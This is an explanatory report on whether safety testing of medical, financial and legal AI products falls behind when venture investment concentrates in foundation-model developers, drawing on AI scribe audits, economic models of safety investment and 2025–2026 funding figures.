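# Whether safety work in medical, financial and legal AI lags when investment concentrates in foundation models

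## What the claim says and how AI products are built

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt or build on, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a handful of well-resourced organisations dominate the development of the most advanced models. These organisations now take a large share of all venture investment. Hospitals, banks and law firms often use the models indirectly, through products such as software that drafts a doctor's notes, checks a loan file or searches case law. The companies that train foundation models make up the model layer, and those that turn them into products for particular uses make up the application layer.

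One claim about this arrangement is that when investors concentrate on the model layer, work on whether medical, financial and legal products are safe falls behind. That may be true, but it combines several claims. Knowing who does what in making a single product helps show which evidence bears on which claim.

### One note-taker, three organisations

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, a language model turns the transcript into a note, and the doctor corrects and signs it. Abridge, a large vendor, supplies more than 300 health systems and handles over 100 million conversations a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands AI decision support to more clinicians*.

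Abridge relies on a developer, the company that trains the foundation model. *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (OpenAI, 2026) names Abridge among the companies that build on OpenAI's API, the connection through which outside software sends text to a model and gets text back. Abridge is the application builder, the company that makes a product for a sector using someone else's model. It also trains some models of its own, and *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026) describes how it combines them with models from developers. The hospital that uses the scribe is the deployer.

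The slides of an April 2026 National Academies workshop, which open with John Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, include a case from Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision at the visit was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Who along the chain could catch this mistake?

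The model's developer probably wouldn't notice an error in a medical scribe's notes. It chose the training data and ran the general safety tests, but it sees little of how the model is used inside the scribe. OpenAI says in its data documentation for API customers that it will not train on what they send unless they opt in. By default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though approved customers can keep their content out of those logs. A mistaken line about tacrolimus might sit in a log for a month, but OpenAI would have no reason to flag it when looking for abuse.

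The developer can change the model for all customers at once, or withdraw it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, although its list of retirements shows three months for GPT-4o, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. When a model is retired, customers also lose any versions they have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples. The application builder then has to test a replacement each time.

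Abridge has a better chance of catching the error because it picks the models, writes their instructions and decides which checks to run before the doctor sees a draft. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, an undated white paper, describes one of these checks. A language model trained on more than 50,000 examples compares each statement in the draft with the transcript and flags those it finds unsupported. A separate system then corrects the flagged statement, deletes it or dismisses the flag. On the company's own benchmark, the checker caught 97% of unsupported statements, against 82% for GPT-4o. If the transcript recorded the decision correctly, a check like this might well have flagged the tacrolimus line.

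Domain evaluation tests whether an AI product is safe and accurate for a particular professional task. The application builder is well placed to do this testing but can do little about the underlying model. Most foundation model vendors allow little or no tracing of what went into their models, according to *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025).

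Unlike both companies, the hospital has access to the patient, the chart and the next visit. It can run a local evaluation, which is domain evaluation on its own data and in its own workflow, and do post-deployment monitoring, which tracks errors and harms after the product is in use. But it may not know which version or model it is testing. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial scribes. None of them provided a version identifier, so the auditors could date the notes but not tell which release had produced them. Sheh and Geappen imagine a hospital chatbot that silently falls back to a generic model whenever its medical model is unavailable. The hospital could forbid this, but only if it knew that the chatbot used two models.

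Monitoring is also limited, at least where it relies on doctors to report problems. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50,123 encounters in which 470 physicians at a large US hospital system used the AI scribe Abridge. Fifty-five physicians left written comments on 467 of the encounters, under 1%, and one of them wrote 151. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. That figure can't be converted into an error rate, because doctors can correct a note without reporting the error.

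So each organisation holds a piece. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture of how the whole system works. They add that some risks arise only from the way the parts interact, and show themselves only in use. (Names for the roles vary. Reed and colleagues write "deployer" for the application builder and "user" for the hospital or bank, and the EU's AI Act has "provider" for the maker of a system.)

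The roles can also merge. Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026) report in *Berta* that Alberta Health Services, a Canadian public health system, built its own scribe on GPT-4o, and that 198 emergency physicians used it over eight months. It cost less than $30 per physician per month. The project's later journal report, *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, puts commercial scribes at $99 to more than $600 and describes them as opaque. Alberta gained control over the templates, the data and the audit trail, but it still depended on a model that OpenAI had trained. OpenAI, in turn, has expanded from developing models to selling a version of ChatGPT directly to hospitals, including UCSF.

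### Three claims in one

"Sector safety work" here means domain evaluation, local evaluation, post-deployment monitoring and the repairs that result. The claim that this work lags can mean three things.

The shortfall claim is that patients, borrowers and clients need more sector safety work than is being done. The growth claim is that sector safety work grows more slowly than spending on models. The causal claim is that concentrated investment produces the shortfall. The causal claim usually relies on some idea of crowding out, where one kind of spending reduces another below what it would otherwise have been.

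The growth claim does not imply the other two, though people infer them from it. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers spend $1,000 million on models this year, and total spending on checking scribes is $10 million, exactly what adequate checking costs. Next year, model spending triples to $3,000 million. The number of hospitals using scribes rises by half, so adequate checking costs $15 million, and actual spending on it is $16 million. Spending on checking has grown by 60% and model spending by 200%, so the growth claim is true, but there is no shortfall for concentrated investment to have caused.

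If hospitals froze their budgets for their own reasons and spending on checking reached only $12 million, the shortfall claim would also be true, by $3 million. The causal claim would still be false, because the freeze would have been just as severe if investors had spread the same $3,000 million over fifty developers. If spending on checking had instead tripled from $2 million to $6 million, it would have kept pace with the models but still left a large shortfall.

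The need for checking depends on how many institutions use a product and on what they let it do. Buying more chips does not by itself increase the number of patients a product affects, although people are tempted to give riskier tasks to more capable models. The ratio of safety spending to model spending is therefore very weak evidence, on its own, of whether safety work lags.

The need for safety work is hard to measure. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 scribe notes. When they varied the standard of review on a sample of the notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. Anyone who claims that safety work falls short therefore has to state the standard they are using.

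### Four rival answers

The version of the claim closest to the original complaint is that money and talent go to foundation models, leaving the risks of particular sectors unstudied. On this view, a researcher who might have spent three years studying how AI scribes garble drug plans works on general models instead, because the salaries and computing power are there. There is some sign of neglect. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* contrasts the more than 2.5 million notes that a single practice group generated within a year with the far smaller attention given to what it means to hand this first step of the medical record to proprietary systems. Dai and colleagues also call the effects of scribes on patient safety understudied, with most earlier work relying on simulated visits. But a product can be understudied simply because it is new. The application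 layer has also attracted investment, with disclosed venture funding for scribe companies rising from $346 million in 2024 to $1.32 billion in 2025, according to the consultancy Galen Growth.

A more hopeful view is that safer general models make every product built on them safer, an effect called transfer. When Abridge tried GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.2, Asawa and colleagues measured a 25% relative gain on a clinical quality test that physicians had helped to write, and the answers were 30% shorter. These results came mainly from decision support, where the software answers a doctor's medical questions, and less is known about the notes. OpenAI also reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 600,000 outputs of its models. This is a kind of sector safety work, but a count of hospital budgets would miss it because the model developer pays for it. However, *Distinguishing Task-Specific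 and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these depend on the combination of model and use. Abridge's purpose-built check scored 97% against GPT-4o's 82%, which suggests the check added something the general model lacked, though GPT-4o is now an old model and the gap may have narrowed.

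Safety work may be going uncounted, because hospitals, banks and law firms pay for a good deal of it out of their own budgets, which investment data would not show. Banks have long practised model risk management, in which they inventory, independently validate and monitor their models. Hospitals are building something similar. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a programme that the health system piloted on its scribe. A panel of clinicians, data scientists and others rated possible measures from 1 to 9, and a measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. It is unclear whether many deployers do as much. In the workshop slides, Lee describes post-deployment monitoring in practice as "dashboards no one has staff to act on". This is one consultant's judgement, but it is plausible.

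The remaining answer accepts that there may be a shortfall but blames weak liability and regulation, regardless of where investment goes. In Britain the medicines regulator has confirmed that scribes which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Critics replied, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, that this leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. These products commonly run on the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, as the law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. *Beyond Time Saved* asks for a duty on vendors to disclose when they update or swap the underlying model, because voluntary disclosure has not produced the evidence. Wang and colleagues also explain that courts mostly limit liability to harms a company could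 foresee, and the maker of a general-purpose model can foresee few of its uses. If developers face few consequences for carelessness, they would do little safety work even in a market with a hundred developers of equal size.

These answers dispute different parts of the claim. If enough safety work on foundation models carries over to the products built on them, or if deployers spend enough on safety themselves, there is no shortfall. If weak law is the explanation, there is a shortfall, but the concentration of investment did not cause it. Several of these answers could be partly true at once, to different degrees in different sectors.

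### Comparing the sectors

Medicine, finance and law rely on the same few developers. If banks turn out to test their AI products more thoroughly than law firms do, concentrated investment alone cannot explain the difference, because both sectors face the same concentration. The explanation must involve something that differs between them, such as what regulators require, who pays when things go wrong, how large the institutions are, or how soon mistakes are discovered.

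Comparing the three sectors can show that other causes matter, but it cannot show that concentration has no effect, because a slowdown that affected all three equally would leave no difference between them. Concentration might also do more damage where nobody requires testing, in which case the sectors would differ even though investment was partly responsible. To isolate its effect, one would want to see whether safety work in a sector declines as capital concentrates, while legal duties and the number of products in use stay constant. The crowding-out view predicts such a decline, but it is hard to measure.

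The other views are easier to test. If transfer is strong, errors on professional tasks should fall from one model generation to the next even when the product around the model stays the same. If deployers fill the gap from their own budgets, a large teaching hospital should test far more than a small rural one that has bought the same scribe. If law is the deciding factor, safety work should differ within a single hospital between a diagnostic tool that counts as a medical device and a scribe that does not, even when both run on the same model.

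## Economic models of who pays for safety

A company that builds AI scribes might cut its safety budget because nobody rewards it for safety work, or because the developer of the underlying model has already done that work. The budget alone doesn't show which reason applies, but an economic model can help to tell them apart. It sets out what each company earns and pays, assumes that each picks its most profitable option, and derives how much safety results. An economic model can show what could cause a shortfall and under which conditions, but not how much testing takes place in real hospitals or banks.

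Two recent models of this chain of developers and application builders lead to opposite conclusions about whether a weak safety standard can do harm.

### One developer and many firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. The running example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives legal advice that it isn't qualified to give, and the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The developer and the agencies can all make such accidents rarer by collecting more examples for safety training.

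They act in this order:

1. The developer decides how many safety examples to collect (n).
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how many further examples to collect for itself (k).
4. The firms compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the steps in reverse order because a developer choosing n will consider the fees it can charge and the work the firms will do later.

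The accident rate depends on a product's effective safety, n_eff = k + n^ρ, where k is the number of examples from the firm and n is the number from the developer. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, represents transfer from the general model to the firm's product. The firm's examples count in full because they come from its own task. The developer's examples count for less, and the discount grows with their number. If ρ is 0.5, 2,500 of the developer's examples are worth 50 of the firm's, and 10,000 are worth 100. If ρ is 0.3, 10,000 are worth only about 16.

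Each extra example prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so a firm stops once the next example would cost more than it saves. Tsoy calls the total at that point k_m and derives a formula for it:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the firm's cost per example, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, β is how fast they shrink as examples accumulate, and A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its costs. The firm has no reason to care who supplied the safety. It therefore subtracts what the developer has provided and does the rest itself:

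k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose that k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer collects 2,500 examples, each firm collects 50 of its own, and if the developer collects 10,000, each firm collects none. Effective safety is 100 in both cases, so someone who tracked only the firms' budgets would see sector safety work disappear even though the products were as safe as before.

With ρ at 0.3, the same increase by the developer only reduces the number of examples each firm has to collect from about 90 to about 84. If firms then cut their own work to zero, their products would be much less safe. Whether a fall in downstream spending is harmful therefore depends on ρ. The values 0.5 and 0.3 are only illustrations, since Tsoy derives results for any ρ between 0 and 1. Tests of AI on professional tasks give some idea of how large ρ really is.

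### Why the developer stops early

In Tsoy's economic model, the developer pays nothing when an accident happens. It still invests in safety, because a safer AI model saves money for the firms that use it and the developer can charge them for part of that saving. Its incentive to invest is weaker than it would be if it could charge for all of the saving.

In an invented case, 20 firms use the model, collecting an example costs a firm $10 and the developer $1, and each firm pays a flat fee that gives the developer half of the firm's gain from the model. As before, k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5. Under Tsoy's formulas, the developer collects 2,500 examples and each firm collects 50, at a total cost of $12,500. If the developer collected 10,000 instead, the firms would need to collect none, and the same level of safety would cost $10,000 in total.

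The developer won't pay for the extra 7,500 examples. They would cost it $7,500 and save the firms $10,000, but it would recover only half of that, $5,000, in higher fees. The firms would gain as a group by paying the developer, say, $8,000 for the extra work. But each firm bargains separately, after the developer has made its choice, and none has a reason to pay for a benefit that mostly goes to the other nineteen. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

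In this example the developer underinvests, but no product is less safe as a result. Instead, twenty firms duplicate work by each paying for examples that the developer could have supplied to all of them at once. Underinvestment reduces safety only when the developer's contribution is already larger than k_m, because the firms then add nothing to make up for what the developer leaves out. Tsoy finds that this case is more likely when a developer serves many firms, since one investment then earns a return from each of them.

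A fee per token (the small chunk of text by which developers meter use) makes each additional customer more expensive for the firm to serve, so the developer can extract less in total than with a flat fee. If the firms' products are fairly close substitutes, a per-token fee in the case above would reduce the developer's 2,500 examples to about 1,540.

Weak transfer makes general safety work less useful, and it also leads the developer to do less of it. With ρ at 0.3 and a flat fee, the developer would collect only about 130 examples, because the firms would gain so little from them.

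### Why competing firms may do more than is profitable

Competition has two opposing effects on safety spending. As more firms enter a market of fixed size, each sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents, so k_m falls. But a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can charge less and take customers from its rivals, which gives it a reason to spend more on safety. The firm gains when those customers switch, but the industry as a whole does not.

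The second effect can be large. Suppose again that there are 20 firms, that their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and that accident costs halve whenever effective safety doubles. If each firm on its own aims for a safety level of 100, the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit is only about 37. Tsoy also calculates a broader measure, market welfare, which adds the benefit that customers get from the products they buy. On that measure the best level is about 92, so the firms overshoot only slightly.

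In Tsoy's model, competition makes application builders do more safety work, provided that they lose something when accidents happen. This complicates any account in which they neglect safety because they are racing each other. A travel agency may lose something when its chatbot embarrasses it in public, but it is less obvious that the maker of an AI medical scribe does when a doctor corrects the scribe's mistakes without telling anyone.

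### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator to their earlier model, *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). In the earlier model, a developer and one or more specialists (the application builders) take turns improving a product and share the revenue. In the new one, the regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist may raise it further. Either can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

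In the simplest version, the two parties choose only how much safety to add. Revenue is r times the final level of safety, and each party's cost is a constant times the square of the safety it adds. If r is 2, both constants are 1, and a fixed contract splits revenue equally, each party earns 1 for every unit of final safety. Safety gets more expensive as a party adds more, so each stops at 0.5, where the cost of adding slightly more equals what it would earn. Final safety is 1.0, and each party earns 1.0, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.75.

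Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the 1.0 the market already delivers. The developer can now invest nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. The developer then earns 0.9 and spends nothing, which beats the 0.75 it kept before. The specialist earns 0.9, spends 0.81 and keeps 0.09, which is still better than walking away. The rule was meant to protect safety, but it lowers it from 1.0 to 0.9.

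In this example, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. Below 0.75, the developer does better by acting as if the rule didn't exist. At 1.0 or above, safety can't fall, because the floor is at least as high as the level the market would have delivered. The table below shows outcomes for several pairs of floors, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer keeps | Specialist keeps |
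|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| none | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting minimum safety levels for both the developer and the specialist prevents the backfiring only if the developer's minimum is high enough. With a minimum of 0.1, the developer still prefers to do only that much and leave the rest to the specialist. With a minimum of 0.4, complying costs enough that the developer would rather go back to 0.5, where its extra effort brings in more revenue.

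The last row is more surprising, because floors of 1.0 and 2.0 double the level of safety and leave both companies better off than with no regulation. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this. If the developer went up to 1.0 on trust, the specialist would do best by adding its usual 0.5, which would let it keep 1.25 and leave the developer with 0.5. The developer knows this, so it doesn't go up to 1.0 voluntarily. A legal floor binds both companies, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

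Laufer and colleagues prove that, in every game with these quadratic costs where the companies choose only safety and both get a share of the revenue, some weak safety floor on the specialist makes safety lower than it would be without regulation. The effect persists when the companies also choose performance. The June 2025 revision of the paper includes a hypothetical example in which healthcare providers, law firms and financial services are three specialists using the same model. Laufer and colleagues also solved a game with one specialist for a grid of 105,651 pairs of floors. Safety was lower than with no regulation in one region of the grid, and both companies were better off in another.

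US state rules mostly target downstream uses of AI, including healthcare and insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. Laufer, writing for Fast Company Middle East after the paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, cautions that the model does not measure any existing law. Its results therefore do not show that the state rules have backfired. In the example, even the worst possible floor, just above 0.75, lowers safety by only about a quarter. The division of safety work changes far more, and a specialist left with 0.09 might not stay in the market for long.

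### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy proves that a similar floor on the firms never reduces the developer's investment, though a very strict one may lead firms to give up the developer's model. If the firms are aiming for an effective safety of 100 and the regulator demands 90, they still aim for 100. If the regulator demands 120, each firm in the earlier case collects 70 examples instead of 50, and the developer still collects 2,500.

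Tsoy says the difference arises because the backfiring paper simplifies costs and doesn't directly model downstream competition or the bargaining over fees.

One difference between the models is how the application builder responds when the developer does less. Tsoy's firm fills the gap because it has a target that either company can meet. The specialist in the other model adds 0.5 whatever the developer has done. If the developer does less, the product gets worse and the developer loses revenue, which gives it a reason to keep working. A weak regulatory floor removes this loss because the specialist then has to fill the gap, as Tsoy's firms do without any regulation.

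The models also differ in how the developer gets paid. A developer that gets a fixed share of revenue loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates a fee out of what each firm has left after paying for safety, so it collects less if it pushes safety work onto the firms.

Which model is closer to the truth probably varies by contract. A large scribe vendor with a negotiated deal somewhat resembles Tsoy's firm. A start-up that pays the list price per token fits neither model well, since it doesn't bargain or share revenue. Tsoy's model predicts that application builders will cut back their own checks when a developer releases a safer foundation model, while Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that they will keep adding about the same amount.

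A floor on the developer also has a limitation in Tsoy's model, because a low one would not improve safety. In the 20-firm example, requiring the developer to collect 5,000 or 8,000 examples would make no product safer, since the firms would reduce their own work to match. Effective safety would stay at 100 until the requirement passed 10,000. The rule would still be worth having because it would save duplicated spending.

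### How far to trust the assumptions

Both economic models treat safety as a single quantity that developers and application builders can each add to. That seems reasonable for some failures, since an AI model trained not to insult people will probably not insult patients either. It is less clear that general training does much to prevent an AI scribe from writing "continue" when the doctor said to stop a drug.

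Tsoy deals with this in an appendix by allowing several kinds of safety, each with its own transfer exponent. The main results then hold for each kind separately. Firms would leave politeness to the developer and keep working on drug plans themselves. This separation assumes that spending on one kind of safety doesn't reduce the budget for the others, which is natural in a model where firms can always pay for work that is worth its cost. A company with a fixed safety budget would have to choose which kinds to fund.

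Laufer and colleagues assume full transfer, so the specialist starts from exactly the level the developer reached. This assumption affects the backfiring result. If only half of the developer's safety carried over in the example above, the largest possible fall would shrink from about 25% to 10%, because the developer would have contributed less.

"Safety" in Tsoy's model also means only collecting examples and training on them, which is narrower than the work that hospitals and banks do. Neither model includes a separate deployer who tests the product on local data and monitors it afterwards, or a company that is unsure how safe its product is. Tsoy's firm knows its accident costs and can calculate k_m, but a hospital that can't tell which version of a scribe it is running can't make that calculation. Application builders are also often smaller and less technically capable than developers,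 as Reed and colleagues point out, so they may be unable to fill a gap even when doing so would be profitable.

#### Who pays for accidents

In Tsoy's main model, the firms bear all the accident costs and the developer bears none. The usual economic objection to this arrangement goes back to Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents the argument that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to the loss will tend to underinvest in preventing it.

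The developer in Tsoy's model also underinvests in safety. In another appendix, Tsoy divides the firms' existing liability between them and the developer, and has the two sides negotiate fees and the firms' safety work together. Investment stays the same because the developer raises its fee to cover the penalties it now expects to pay.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) instead recommends a joint duty on developers and deployers to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, with a ban on developers passing that duty down the chain by contract. It argues partly that many fixes depend on the context and need both parties to work together. Tsoy's model leaves this out because each party in it can add safety alone. Still, Tsoy's result points to a weakness in the proposal, because it is much harder for a law to stop a developer from charging customers more than to forbid a clause that shifts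 the duty to them.

Increasing total liability leads both sides to invest more if better training can prevent most accidents. If most accidents would happen anyway, the extra penalties mainly reduce profits, and investment can fall because there is less business to protect.

#### Enforcement

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for anyone who misses the safety floor. Both assumptions require a regulator who can measure safety. This is difficult in medicine, where the failure rate that Fox and colleagues found in scribe notes depended heavily on the standard of review.

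Poor enforcement could make the backfiring worse. Suppose the developer invests nothing because it counts on the 0.9 floor, but the specialist finds that nobody checks and adds only its usual 0.5. Safety is then half of what it would be without the rule.

#### Harm to patients and clients

For medicine, finance and law, the most important omission from Tsoy's main welfare measure is probably customer harm that companies don't pay for. The measure includes companies' profits and customers' benefit from the products, but not, for example, the harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose and never learns why.

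Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and its effect on the earlier numbers is considerable. The 20 competing firms aimed for 100, slightly more than the 92 that was best on the main measure. Suppose now that patients suffer uncompensated harm as large as the firms' own accident costs, and that training reduces it equally well. The best level rises to about 128, and the firms fall well short of it. In fact 100 becomes too little as soon as the uncompensated harm is more than about a fifth of what accidents cost the firms. (If training could do little about the harm, Tsoy's formula might recommend less safety work instead, because safer and therefore cheaper products would sell more and spread the harm that remains.)

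A fifth is a low threshold for a sector in which patients or borrowers seldom find out that software made the mistake. So the shortfall claim can easily be true in this model even if every firm can raise as much money as it wants, and the shortfall would then arise because companies don't pay for the harm they do.

### The missing link to capital

Neither model limits the supply of capital, so application builders can pay for all the safety work that is worth its cost to them, however much the developer spends. In Tsoy's model, a firm may substitute the developer's safety work for its own, but the product is still at least as safe. The models therefore can't show whether concentrated investment causes underfunding.

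Tsoy does consider what happens when there are more developers, which is a separate question from the supply of capital but close to the original complaint. Tsoy argues that rival developers give each firm a better alternative, which lowers fees but leaves investment in safety unchanged. That seems to hold only if each developer keeps the same number of customers. If two developers split the 20 firms evenly, each can charge only ten firms for the benefit, so under the formula each collects 625 examples instead of 2,500. Every firm then has to collect 75 examples itself instead of 50. Effective safety remains at 100, but application builders do more of the work in the less concentrated market, so concentration might help where transfer is strong.

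To test the crowding-out claim, a model would need a limited supply of money or skilled people, so that what developers take becomes unavailable or more expensive to others. It would have to let application builders choose between safety and other spending, such as new features or sales staff, because a company short of cash may cut those before safety. It would also need to separate the amount invested in foundation models from the number of companies that receive it, since a large enough amount could use up the supply however many developers shared it. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) come a little closer, with a model in which two competing firms pay a provider for the computing they need to adapt its foundation model. But they study quality and consumer surplus, and having to pay for computing is different from facing a shortage of capital.

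There is evidence from older industries that a shortage of funds can reduce safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at companies rose with debt and with sudden losses of cash flow, and fell when cash flow unexpectedly improved. This happened even though injuries substantially reduced the companies' value. If application builders behave the same way, a shortage of funds would reduce safety even where safety is profitable.

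Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. Extra cash by itself reduced injuries, in line with Cohn and Wardlaw. But when the price of a mine's metal went up, injuries and safety violations rose substantially, even though the mine was earning more, because safety work took time away from digging, which had become more valuable. An AI company in a boom may likewise have plenty of money but not want to delay a release for another month of testing. Safety work would then lag because demand was high, and giving application builders more capital might not help. However, mines and software companies are very different businesses, and these studies measured injuries to workers, not harm to customers.

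Changing one number in Tsoy's model gives a rough idea of what scarcity would do. Suppose developers' demand for money and staff doubles what the firms that build applications pay for safety work, from $10 an example to $20, while the developer still pays $1. The firms' target drops from 100 to about 71. With ρ at 0.5, the developer profits from doing much more, because its work now saves the firms more. It collects about 6,300 examples, the firms collect none, and effective safety is about 79. With ρ at 0.3, the developer's contribution remains tiny and safety falls to 71. Crowding out would therefore most harm the kinds of safety that transfer least, which are probably the most specific to a profession.

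The calculation assumes the doubling, which needs evidence. A general shortage of capital seems unlikely for scribe companies, whose disclosed venture funding almost quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. A shortage of people is more plausible. If developers bid up the salaries of the few researchers who understand both language models and clinical work, each test could become more expensive even for well-funded application builders, and especially for hospitals.

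## Where investment and safety budgets go

Start-ups other than OpenAI and Anthropic are, as a group, raising more than they used to, which suggests that the two companies are not draining the supply of venture capital. Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, cites figures from Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding, showing that start-ups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, against $440 billion in the whole of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of that $510 billion, or 43%, and other start-ups raised the remaining $293 billion.

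That left $293 billion for other start-ups in six months. In 2025 the two companies reportedly took 14%, or about $62 billion, which left about $378 billion for other start-ups over the whole year. The other start-ups' share fell from 86% to 57%, but the amount they raised per month rose by about 55%, from $31.5 billion to $49 billion, so quoting only the share gives the false impression that their funding is shrinking.

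The quarterly figures allow a rough test of crowding out, because OpenAI and Anthropic raised far more in some quarters than in others. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) lists the largest American deals of the first quarter, using PitchBook data, including $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter, and neither company had a new round on that scale in the third. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives Crunchbase's total for the third quarter as $159 billion.

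| Period | All start-ups ($bn) | OpenAI and Anthropic ($bn) | Everyone else ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average quarter | 110 | 16 | 94 |
| 2026, first quarter | 305 | 152 | 153 |
| 2026, second quarter | 205 | 65 | 140 |
| 2026, third quarter | 159 | no new megaround | about 159 |

If the two developers had been competing with everyone else for the same money, the others should have gained much of the $152 billion once it became available again. They raised only $6 billion more in the third quarter than in the first. Three quarters of data are limited evidence, and investors don't simply shift money from one quarter to the next, but strong crowding out should still have produced a larger increase than this.

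One reason may be that the largest rounds draw on a different kind of investor. In the second-quarter report from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan compares investing in frontier AI companies to private infrastructure finance, with very large cheques and long waits for returns. Such an investor who missed out on OpenAI might have bought a share of a power station instead, and seems unlikely to have funded a company that checks clinical notes.

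The totals are less certain than they look. For the third quarter, Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reports a total from the accountants KPMG that is $12 billion above Crunchbase's. Dina's *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (2026) puts OpenAI's first-quarter fundraising at $110 billion, not $122 billion. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) cites PitchBook for the claim that the two companies received more than 60% of American venture money in the first half, but $217 billion is only 53% of PitchBook's own American total. None of these differences is large enough to reverse the comparison with 2025.

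### Who got the other $293 billion

A few more very large deals account for some of the rise. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in the first quarter and the driverless-car company Waymo raised $16 billion. Without them, the $293 billion falls to $257 billion. For 2025, TechRound reports that five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Scale AI and Project Prometheus) together raised about $84 billion, which leaves $356 billion for the rest. With these amounts excluded, the monthly amount still rose by about 44%.

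*PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) reports $412.7 billion of American venture investment in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Deals under $100 million made up $51.4 billion of that. Their share of the total fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Based on those shares, they received about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and an annual pace of $103 billion in 2026.

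Funding for ordinary-sized rounds in the United States has barely changed. Most of the growth outside OpenAI and Anthropic came from other very large rounds, many for companies with no connection to medicine, law or lending. Companies that raised billion-dollar rounds in the second quarter included Anduril, which makes weapons, and Cognition, which makes coding software. In the third quarter, 27 companies worldwide raised $1 billion or more each, together accounting for about a third of all funding.

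Flat funding could mean that small companies would have raised the same amount whatever happened to the developers, or that an AI boom would normally have lifted them too but the developers absorbed the increase. Funding tables cannot separate these explanations, because the second depends on what would have happened otherwise. Other figures in the PitchBook-NVCA report tend to support the first. An estimated 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the half-year, a record pace. The median AI company raising a Series A, usually the first large round, was valued at $83 million before the investment, compared with $44 million for companies outside AI. A start-up building AI for hospitals does not appear short of funding compared with one outside AI.

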